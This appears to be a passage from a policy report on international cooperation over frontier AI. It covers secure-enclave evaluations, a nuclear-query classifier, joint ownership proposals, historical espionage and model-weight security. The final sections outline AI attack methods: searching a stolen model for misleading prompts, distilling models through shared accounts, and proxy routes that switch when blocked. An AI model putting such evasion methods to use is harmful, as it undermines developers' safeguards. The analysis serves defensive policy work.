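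Secure computing is meant to keep each side's material hidden from the other. The model and the questions go into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Both sides first use invented data to agree on the test program. The hardware then produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which both sides can check before sending in their encrypted files. The program runs, returns only the agreed results and erases the rest.

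*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of this method by the British institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for secret material. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

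*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods still protected evaluators' secrets poorly. In August 2026 Singapore's institute tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unreleased prompts. The institute could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this kind of testing as especially useful for cyber security and government tests.

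This was an advance on the 2024 trial because both sides now had something to lose. But the enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Singapore had to trust that the hardware and the signed record would keep Google out. Researchers have found leaks in earlier enclaves, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of signals between many chips could expose more. A nuclear weapons agency might therefore refuse to put its questions there. The enclave also doesn't stop the agreed result itself from revealing too much.

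### The American filter for nuclear questions

The remaining solution is to write stand-in questions that resemble the secret ones without containing the secret. The best-documented case involves Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. From April 2024, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading model had been tested in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

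After a year of these tests, the two sides wanted a filter that could recognise worrying conversations in ordinary use. The NNSA could not hand over its classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic built the filter, a classifier, from this list. The company then generated harmful and harmless test prompts from the agency's examples. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic adjusted the filter, and they repeated the process.

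FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the filter missed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts.

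These percentages show roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. The filter's only errors were the harmful prompts it missed, which were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives a harmful share of about 73%. Out of 300 prompts, about 220 were therefore harmful and 80 harmless, and the filter missed 11 or 12.

The filter flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but such a small sample is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45). If 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the filter with that error rate would flag about 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones.

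Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the filter on a share of Claude's real conversations. During a crisis in the Middle East, the filter flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. The company's account gives no error rates for real conversations.

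The stand-ins protected both sides' secrets, as intended, but they were a less demanding test of the filter because the same list and the agency's examples shaped both the filter and the questions. The filter could miss a weapons question that the agency had not thought to describe, and the test would not reveal the failure.

Only one government took part, but two could use the same procedure. British weapons scientists, for example, could check an American list against their own knowledge and return only corrections that both governments were willing to share with a company.

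### Tests and access among close allies

Britain and the United States have done the most joint testing of unreleased models. Their institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Anthropic later gave both institutes access to its systems at several stages of development, as its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* records similar voluntary work with OpenAI. Both companies are American, so the British institute's access depends on their goodwill and on US export policy. By September 2026, Anthropic had reportedly withheld a model from the British institute.

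The Five Eyes governments have relied on companies for access to cyber models too. In April 2026 OpenAI began briefing the group on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and vetting its members for access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations, and the US National Security Agency was testing it. Neither company's programme included a joint test, so each government would apparently use the models on its own.

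In June the cyber agencies of all five countries jointly warned that leading models would soon transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* notes that the warning came shortly after the American order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models. When the five governments publicly agreed on the danger, four of them risked losing access to the models that posed it.

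Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to regular exchanges on what leading models can do and how to test them, and to better information sharing, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so for now the renewal mainly offers a secure way to share results that each country obtains separately.

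### What the joint tests have changed

The exercises have most clearly changed the testers' own methods. After the confusion over the mathematics scores, the members agreed beforehand on prompts and software for the second exercise's cyber tests, which made the results faster to review. In the third, they added a second judge model and kept the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheets so that annotators would not simply copy them. They also used an American version of one cyber benchmark, although the United States did not take part in that exercise.

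No network exercise is publicly known to have delayed or stopped the release of a model. The report on the second exercise warned readers not to treat its results as a judgment of whether any system was safe or fit for release, and the models it named were already public. Bilateral tests can influence a company earlier because the testers may find weaknesses before release, but the company decides how to respond.

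The exercises have also done little to help the weaker partners test models on their own. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and annotated the answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan annotators could spot the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring system. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

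Such a division of labour would matter more with secret material. A partner that contributes questions but cannot run the model must first show them to whoever does. Kenya gave away little sensitive information this way in the network's exercises, because its questions were about phishing and impersonation. A state with questions about its own weapons or power grid would have to run the model itself or trust an enclave to keep the questions secret.

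## Jointly owned projects: votes, costs and delays

Joint testing leaves a model with its owner, usually a private company. Several researchers have proposed that governments instead own a leading AI project together and decide among themselves who may use its models. No such project exists, so the proposals rely on older bodies that several states or their companies owned jointly, chiefly Intelsat, CERN, Airbus and ITER, none of which built anything like an LLM.

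### Three proposals

The proposals all concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time. At present these are LLMs, many of which can also handle images. Two proposals also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that could do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people.

The most detailed plan comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, based the plan on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) then turned the idea into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan,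 South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is also important to chipmaking but would not be a founder, because its presence could keep China from joining later.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders 15% between them. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that agree to stop training frontier models. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision.

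Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. The founders would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Both measures are meant to stop the American government from seizing the project once it succeeds. They may offer less protection than they seem to, because a data centre normally needs usable weights to run a model, and whoever controls the building could try to copy them.

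The partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would give the United States more control. It would include allied democracies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by payment, but expects that any of these would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The American government would therefore probably decide after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. His closest model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies paid at three levels and received technology, contracts and aircraft according to their level.

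The third plan leaves out both the United States and China. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and computing power to reach the frontier alone. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November, names no members and sets no voting rule. It proposes that appointed managers make decisions quickly while member states oversee them.

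| Question | Forethought | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the members? | Nine founders, led by the US; others can buy in | The US, allied democracies and companies | Unnamed middle powers |
| How do they vote? | By shares; extra consent for major decisions | The US decides after consulting | Not settled |
| Who holds the weights? | Founders hold encrypted parts | A US-based project; possibly licensed bodies in allied states | Members would choose |
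| Who pays? | Members, in proportion to shares | Governments, companies and investors | Members, in money, computing power, data or staff |
| Who may use the model for defence? | No specific rule; deployment is a major decision | The US first, allies with limited access | Stronger armed forces are an aim, but there is no rule |

The last row is the least developed, although a defence ministry would probably ask about it first. Under Forethought's plan, four founders could apparently block a military deployment that the United States wanted. American senators objected to a similar British veto in the Quebec Agreement once they learned of it, and Congress might well object to this one too.

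### How American control of Intelsat declined

In the early 1960s the American government wanted a worldwide satellite network largely for prestige. The Soviet Union had put the first person in space, but the United States led in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned a network that would have served mainly rich countries. Congress instead created a new company, COMSAT, in 1962. Two years later the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own the network together as Intelsat, with COMSAT as manager.

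Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but to pass 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required some European support. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with the support of all three the United States could then pass those decisions without Europe. Forethought reports that in practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

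The Europeans could not yet build a rival network, but they expected the American lead to shrink, so they insisted on a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Before these agreements took effect, the United States had already secured what it cared about most, the use of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat's network had covered the world since 1969.

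The choice of orbit shaped the network for years, so control mattered more to the United States early on than later. An AI project would face a similarly important choice with each new model. The United States might also expect its lead in AI to grow, which Forethought concedes would make it less willing to give up later influence for a quick agreement.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for defence. Armed forces put their secret traffic on separate satellites, and American arms rules limited what Intelsat could learn from the military systems. Intelsat's members could share a civilian network partly because the most sensitive users relied on other satellites. A joint LLM project for intelligence or weapons science would have to serve those users. A departing member could also copy the project's main asset, the model file, which would not have been possible with a satellite.

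### CERN, Airbus and ITER

Advocates most often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Its 1953 convention rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote and pays roughly according to its national income.

These rules were easy to keep because nobody knew of a weapon that depended on high-energy particle collisions. States that wanted reactors or atomic bombs developed them in national programmes. CERN's members therefore gave up little by being open, and openness reassured them about working with West Germany eight years after the war. Belfield sees a "serious disanalogy" because frontier AI has far more military uses. If a joint project published its weights, every rival could download them, and no convention could stop foreign armies from using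 them. Keeping the weights secret for its members' armed forces would sacrifice the openness that made CERN acceptable to so many governments.

CERN's practice of funding one accelerator at a time transfers better. Each accelerator was larger than the last, and members could judge the results before committing to another. Belfield proposes that an AI project do the same, starting with a pilot model and then deciding on the next data centre every year or two.

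Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German manufacturers, which Spanish and British firms later joined. British factories made the wings, German ones much of the fuselage, and Spanish ones the horizontal tail. The French built the cockpit section and assembled the early aircraft in Toulouse. Engineers could divide the work this way because they could specify exactly where the wing met the fuselage, which let the two factories work separately. Even so, in 2006 wiring from Hamburg did not fit the new A380 in Toulouse, partly because the sites used different versions of their design software. Deliveries fell about two years behind schedule.

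Four countries can build separate parts of an Airbus aircraft and ship them to Toulouse for assembly, but they cannot divide an LLM this way because training adjusts its weights together. FlexOlmo, the mixture of experts described earlier, comes closest, since each data owner trains a separate block, but every owner starts from the same finished model. Partners could more easily divide the work around the main training run, such as cleaning data, writing tests and fine-tuning for different languages.

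The ITER fusion project has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Although the machine is hard to divide, they contribute mostly finished components instead of money, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, both built sections of the vacuum vessel. The central organisation had to fit everything together but could not give orders to the national agencies that managed the suppliers.

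ITER's original schedule set the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, for 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. Some vessel sections were misshapen at the edges where welders had to join them, and cooling pipes had cracked. The pandemic and questions from the French nuclear regulator added to the delay. A single country might have had many of the same problems, because nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size.

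Training an LLM follows a known method on chips that are already in production, so a joint project should not need decades. But ITER's results will still be valuable if they arrive late, while a language model that arrives two years late may be worth very little.

### The square-root rule

Defence economists have a rule of thumb for the cost of working together. Total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners, and development time with the cube root:

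C_n = C_1 × √n

T_n = T_1 × ∛n

Here n is the number of partners, and C_1 and T_1 are the cost and time for one state working alone. A project that would cost one state 100 and take ten years would cost four partners 200 in all, or 50 each, and take about sixteen years.

| Partners | Total cost by the rule | Cost to each | Ten-year project takes | Official British estimates of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
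| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 years | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 71 | 12.6 years | 141 and 143 |
| 3 | 173 | 58 | 14.4 years | 161 and 179 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 15.9 years | 196 |
| 9 | 300 | 33 | 20.8 years | None |

Each new partner saves the others less than the one before. A fourth partner cuts each existing partner's cost from 58 to 50 but adds a year and a half to the project.

The rule assumes equal shares, but under Forethought's plan the United States would pay 52%. With nine founders, the total would be 300, so the United States would pay 156, compared with 100 to build the same model alone. It would save money only if the total stayed below about 192. Forethought lists cost-sharing first among the plan's attractions for Washington, but the project would have to be much more efficient than the rule predicts to deliver that saving.

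### How well the data support the rule

The rule seems to have come from the experience of aircraft cost estimators, and no theory yields exactly a square root. The British economist Keith Hartley has discussed it in his work on European arms projects. He attributes the inefficiency of joint projects to work-sharing and to duplicate procurement and management bodies.

The last column of the table comes from the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001). The British auditors found five projects, including the Tornado and Eurofighter aircraft, for which officials had estimated the cost of both a joint and a national version. The figures fit the rule so closely that officials may have used it to produce some of them. They are also forecasts made when the projects were approved, and the auditors acknowledge that nobody can check the estimate for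 a version that Britain never built. The five cases are therefore useful evidence of what experienced estimators expected, but they do not test what cooperation actually cost.

One likely cause of the extra cost is *juste retour*, or "fair return", the principle that each country's firms should receive work worth as much as the country pays. Governments then give contracts to firms that are not the cheapest, or set up several production lines where one would do. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008) cites estimates that this can add 33% to 100% to the cost of a programme. Intelsat avoided most of the problem by distributing contracts in proportion to investment only when price and quality were competitive.

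The evidence on delays is less favourable to the rule. The National Audit Office found that 36 joint projects were running an average of 28 months late, and that project managers blamed cooperation for about 11 of those months. Davies's study for the US Air Force's Air University, which used the office's later reports from 1999 to 2013, found that national projects were 22 months late on average and collaborative ones 17. The collaborative group looks better than it should because it includes off-the-shelf purchases of equipment that others had already developed, such as the American C-17 transport aircraft.

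Both studies measured lateness against the original plan, while the rule concerns total time. A joint project that was planned to take sixteen years and did so would count as on time. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, looked at development times directly and found no evidence that more partners made them longer. A comparison of Airbus with Boeing supported the same conclusion. Their sample was small, but this is the most relevant test, and it is evidence against the cube-root rule.

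Heuninckx suggests that joint projects take little or no longer than national ones once development is under way, but can lose years beforehand while governments agree on requirements, money and shares of the work. The Eurofighter partners needed a year to agree on the aircraft's performance and three more to decide which parts needed new designs. The partners in a NATO frigate project set aside no time for such talks, and it collapsed when they discovered how much they disagreed.

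Partners can also reopen negotiations partway through a project. In 1993 Germany cut its order for a joint artillery-locating radar from 28 systems to 5. According to the National Audit Office, the price of each system rose by a quarter, and the partners lost 42 months agreeing on a cheaper programme. France's public auditors later advised their government to work with only two or three partners equally willing to keep paying, and to choose a single main contractor (Defense News' *Is European cooperation a drag on arms programs?* (2018)).

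The square root is a reasonable first guess for cost, but the cube root is doubtful as a general law of delay. The cube root may still give a rough idea of the time lost if one counts the talks before a project begins.

### What a delay means for a language model

If one state could plan, train and release a frontier model in 12 months, four partners would need 19 months and nine would need 25 under the cube-root rule. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had a successor about three months later.

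Four partners would thus release their model seven months late. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months in some abilities and more than six in others. The partners might therefore spend billions on a model no better than an open-weight model they could download.

States might still want a joint model that was somewhat behind, as insurance against losing access to other models, at least for tasks such as translation that do not need the newest one. The blueprint points out that some licences for downloadable models forbid most military uses, and that governments may stop companies from releasing the weights of more dangerous models. Seven months after the blueprint appeared, Washington's order against Fable and Mythos showed that access to closed models can also end overnight.

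The rule may also exaggerate the delay for an LLM. Much of the cost is chips and electricity, and their price need not rise when four governments share the bill. If the partners hired one company to train the model at one site, they would avoid much of the duplication that slowed joint aircraft projects. Spreading the work over several countries could bring that duplication back. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites, although the newer methods described earlier have narrowed that gap.

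Governments would find it difficult to accept a single site, even though it would be the sensible engineering choice. Taxpayers in the other countries would be paying for a foreign data centre and foreign jobs. Those countries' armed forces would also depend on the host, which would revive the worry about dependence that led the partners to cooperate.

Even an efficient partnership would need a lot of money. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the most expensive computing cluster $20.6 billion. These may be underestimates. The blueprint projects $1.1 billion for a leading run in 2026, but according to its notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion as early as that year. The partners would also have to buy most of their chips from American companies, so they would remain exposed to American export controls.

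The blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership could try to recruit these people, but the figure is weak evidence of how many would come, since it includes, for example, a Canadian who has spent years at an American company.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that a joint project would make decisions too slowly. Forethought accepts that bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind competitors or make dangerous mistakes. Its main remedy is to give the project a monopoly. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. With a long lead, the project would have time to pause and test its models.

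That reply works only if outsiders stop training too. Forethought proposes offering them shares, cheap access to the models and trade in AI products, and excluding those that refuse. China could plausibly refuse and keep training. The members would then have shut down their own competing laboratories while their main rival continued, and they would lose part of their lead with every month of negotiation.

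The blueprint responds that the partnership need not lead. Its supporters point to Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier for less money. These examples show that a small budget can be enough, but each company has a single management, so they do not show that a committee of governments could use the money as well. The blueprint is more convincing when it argues that better datasets, trained staff and public data centres would be useful even if the joint model performed poorly.

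Another objection is that one project with no permitted competitors would concentrate power. Belfield and Forethought both reply that the alternative may be worse, because a single government or company could control the most capable AI. To misuse a joint model, a leader would have to persuade or deceive several other governments. Belfield adds that rivals would fear a coalition less than a purely American project, since a coalition could hardly prepare a surprise attack in secret.

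Other governments could restrain the United States more under Forethought's plan than under Belfield's. Forethought's plan gives the other founders a veto over major decisions, though American law could still override it if Congress had not approved the treaty. Under Belfield's plan, allies could only complain or leave, and an ally that left would lose access to data centres in the United States. Belfield notes that allies have some leverage because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but he doubts that East Asian governments would use it against the United States, which protects them from China.

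A larger membership also means more people who could steal the weights. Belfield proposes that American security agencies guard the project, and he argues that the Five Eyes already share similarly sensitive secrets. He ranks an allied project above both a private and a purely national one on five of his seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

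Governments that find joint ownership too slow could share research instead. In the late 1990s the British defence ministry spent about £40 million a year on joint research programmes and valued the technology it received at about £200 million. It valued information exchanges, which required almost no extra spending, at another £280 million a year. The National Audit Office cautions that these values are the subjective judgments of the ministry's own experts. But partners in such programmes do not have to agree on a single product, and trying to do so caused much of the delay in the joint aircraft and frigate projects.

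## Theft, leaks and tampering

When states share research, a security failure at one partner can expose the others' secrets. Older joint programmes lost secrets through a partner's scientist, a subcontractor's employee and a small company's passwords. None of these cases involved AI, but a joint language model programme would have the same weak points. It would also have new ones, because an intruder can copy a finished model in one go, and an ordinary user can copy some of its abilities by asking it questions.

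### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic project in 1941. Late that year he offered his services to Soviet intelligence, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service, MI5. When Britain sent scientists to the United States under the Quebec Agreement, he went with them. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York and, from August 1944, on bomb design at Los Alamos.

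*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, lists what Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, including written data on weapons work at Los Alamos, British research after the war, and gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The United States had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, before it found that diffusion was far superior. With Fuchs's information, Soviet scientists could avoid many of the same mistakes.

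British vetting failed first, as the MI5 files described in *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) show. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs had been a communist, but the information came from the Gestapo, and nobody seems to have examined it. Officials asked only whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain. One MI5 officer objected that a quiet man might still be passing on secrets, but MI5 cleared Fuchs anyway. Another officer thought Fuchs would be "rather safer in America" because he would find it hard to meet communists there.

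American officials did not check the British scientists' backgrounds independently. Britain had assured them in writing that its scientists were loyal, and they did not ask for the evidence "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation", as the congressional study put it. In 1944 an MI5 officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's "proclivities". Even in November 1947, after Congress had restricted atomic exchanges, the US Atomic Energy Commission took only 16 days to approve a British request to clear Fuchs for another visit.

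The joint structure therefore exposed the most secret American laboratory to a British mistake. But a purely American project would have leaked too, since David Greenglass, a machinist, and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, were both Americans who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that security staff at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read mail but did not catch a single spy. A purely American project would probably also have been slower. The congressional study reports that American scientists almost unanimously believed they could not have built the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues.

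Estimates of how much time the Soviet Union gained are fairly consistent. The congressional study concluded that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission credited Fuchs with saving it one to two years, according to a newspaper report of November 1950, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to calculate, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the material and repeated the work themselves. Most of the Soviet effort went into producing uranium and plutonium, which the scientists had to work out mostly on their own.

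American codebreakers exposed Fuchs as a spy in 1949, and the United States, Britain and Canada suspended their atomic talks when British police arrested him the following February, according to the British government's history blog, *What's the Context?* (2020). *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how Britain then introduced much more intrusive background checks, partly to reassure Washington. MI5 also kept several of Fuchs's colleagues under surveillance for years, which damaged some of their careers.

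### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

The Netherlands, Britain and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to enrich uranium together, as Bannink recounts. Their consortium, Urenco, used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, an Amsterdam company that was the main subcontractor for the Dutch centrifuge programme.

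Khan copied the 4M, a Dutch centrifuge very advanced for its time, according to a secret government report cited by the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland. In 1974 he also spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating documents on a newer German design. By most accounts his clearance did not cover this material, but the project needed someone who could read technical German.

The check that failed was therefore a Dutch one, at a subcontractor whose staff the British and West German governments did not vet. Khan could probably have copied the Dutch machine without Urenco, but the joint project made the loss worse by bringing the German design to Almelo.

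Dutch officials investigated the affair for the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, they could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him. The version parliament received left out the 4M, and the public learned of that part only in 2005.

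A Dutch court later sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for writing two letters that asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. An appeals court acquitted him on a technicality, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. The letters suggest that the copied designs were not enough. Khan also needed parts, and *The Khan Affair*, a 1980 cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, mentions the export of 6,500 special hard tubes from the Netherlands. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) concludes that former teachers and colleagues helped him, some of them unwittingly.

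Pakistan gained a working enrichment programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that international inspectors had found centrifuge equipment based on Urenco's designs in both Iran and Libya. Urenco's three governments had no control over any of these transfers.

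### F-35 data at a small contractor

In July 2016 intruders broke into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The national cyber security agency learned of the breach only in November, according to SecurityWeek's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Data Stolen in Australia Defence Hack*. The intruders took about 30 gigabytes of data subject to American arms export rules, the South China Morning Post reported. The data covered the F-35 fighter, a patrol aircraft, a transport aircraft, guided bomb kits and several naval vessels. An official called the breach "extensive and extreme", although a government spokesperson said none of the data was classified (Space Daily's *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack*).

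The firm had not changed the default passwords on services that anyone could reach over the internet, according to *Australia’s military information hacked, F-35 data stolen*. American export law restricted who could receive the data but did not ensure that a small recipient abroad had basic security.

Countries that paid to develop the F-35 expected work for their own industries, so the programme spread technical data across many foreign firms, which is where the intruders found it. But American contractors also lost F-35 data, and in 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of it.

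Nobody has shown which state gained from the Australian theft, if any did. The defence industry minister, Christopher Pyne, said the government did not know who the attacker was. The intruders used a tool popular with Chinese cyber criminals, but this is weak evidence of Chinese involvement because others can use it too. Some commentators think Chinese stealth fighters that resemble the F-35 draw on stolen data, but engineers with similar requirements often arrive at similar shapes.

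### Copying the weights

The Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after receiving Fuchs's papers, and Khan still had to find thousands of tubes. Someone who steals a language model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The model with 70 billion weights described earlier fills 140 gigabytes. Engineers often compress such models to half a byte per weight, with a small loss of quality. That would reduce the file to 35 gigabytes, only slightly more than the intruders took from the Australian firm.

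If the partners had fine-tuned the model on secret reports, someone who stole it might be able to extract passages from them. The thief could also search in private for prompts that mislead the model, then use them against the partners' headquarters. Retraining would not fully solve this, because a new version trained on the same data would probably share many of the old one's weaknesses. But the stolen copy would become outdated, as a partner's copy would.

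In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
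| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states' cyber agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 kinds of attack, including hacking, bribery and break-ins. It judged that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Security has improved since then. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, such as requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. But the company did not design them to stop the most capable states or insiders with the most privileged access. The controls roughly matched RAND's security level 3, except against some insiders, while a joint defence model would need level 4 or 5.

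A programme run by governments could be better protected than a company, since intelligence agencies could help guard it. But RAND recommended keeping the weights in as few places as possible and giving few people access to them, while collaboration usually adds both. If outgoing data were limited to one megabit per second, an intruder would need 13 days to copy a 140-gigabyte model, which gives the defenders time to notice. Partners that regularly send each other new weights have to allow much faster transfers, which could hide a theft.

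### Know-how in people's heads

The 1951 congressional study concluded that vetting people matters more than fences or document control. About 200,000 people took part in the wartime atomic projects, but only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union information of major importance. The rest knew only what their own jobs required, and many did not know that they were working on a bomb.

A language model programme also depends on a few people who know, for example, why a training run is failing or which mixture of data works best. They can take much of this knowledge to their next job without copying a file. The wartime solution was to divide such knowledge among staff, but a joint programme often exists to share it. DSO's staff learned from Mistral's engineers by sharing a development environment with them, and a spy there could have learned the same things.

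Wellerstein explains that the better-informed American generals wanted secrecy to make it slower and more expensive for other countries to build the bomb, and did not expect it to stop them for ever. Secrecy about training methods also only delays competitors and raises their costs, and the delay may be much shorter. If good open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, a joint programme may gain little by hiding general methods that competitors will soon discover. It has more reason to protect its military data and its knowledge of where its model fails.

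### Distillation

Distillation requires only the model's answers as training data, so a copier can do it without a break-in. Answers that show the model's reasoning step by step are especially useful.

A rough calculation shows how little time and computation this can take. Suppose the copier wants 5 billion pieces of text and has 1,000 accounts, each receiving 50 pieces a second. Collecting the text would take about 28 hours. Training a model with 70 billion weights on it would then take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9), or about 2 × 10^21 operations, one three-thousandth of what the original training needed. The copier still needs a decent base model, and the result will usually be weaker than the original.

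On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of pieces of text from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

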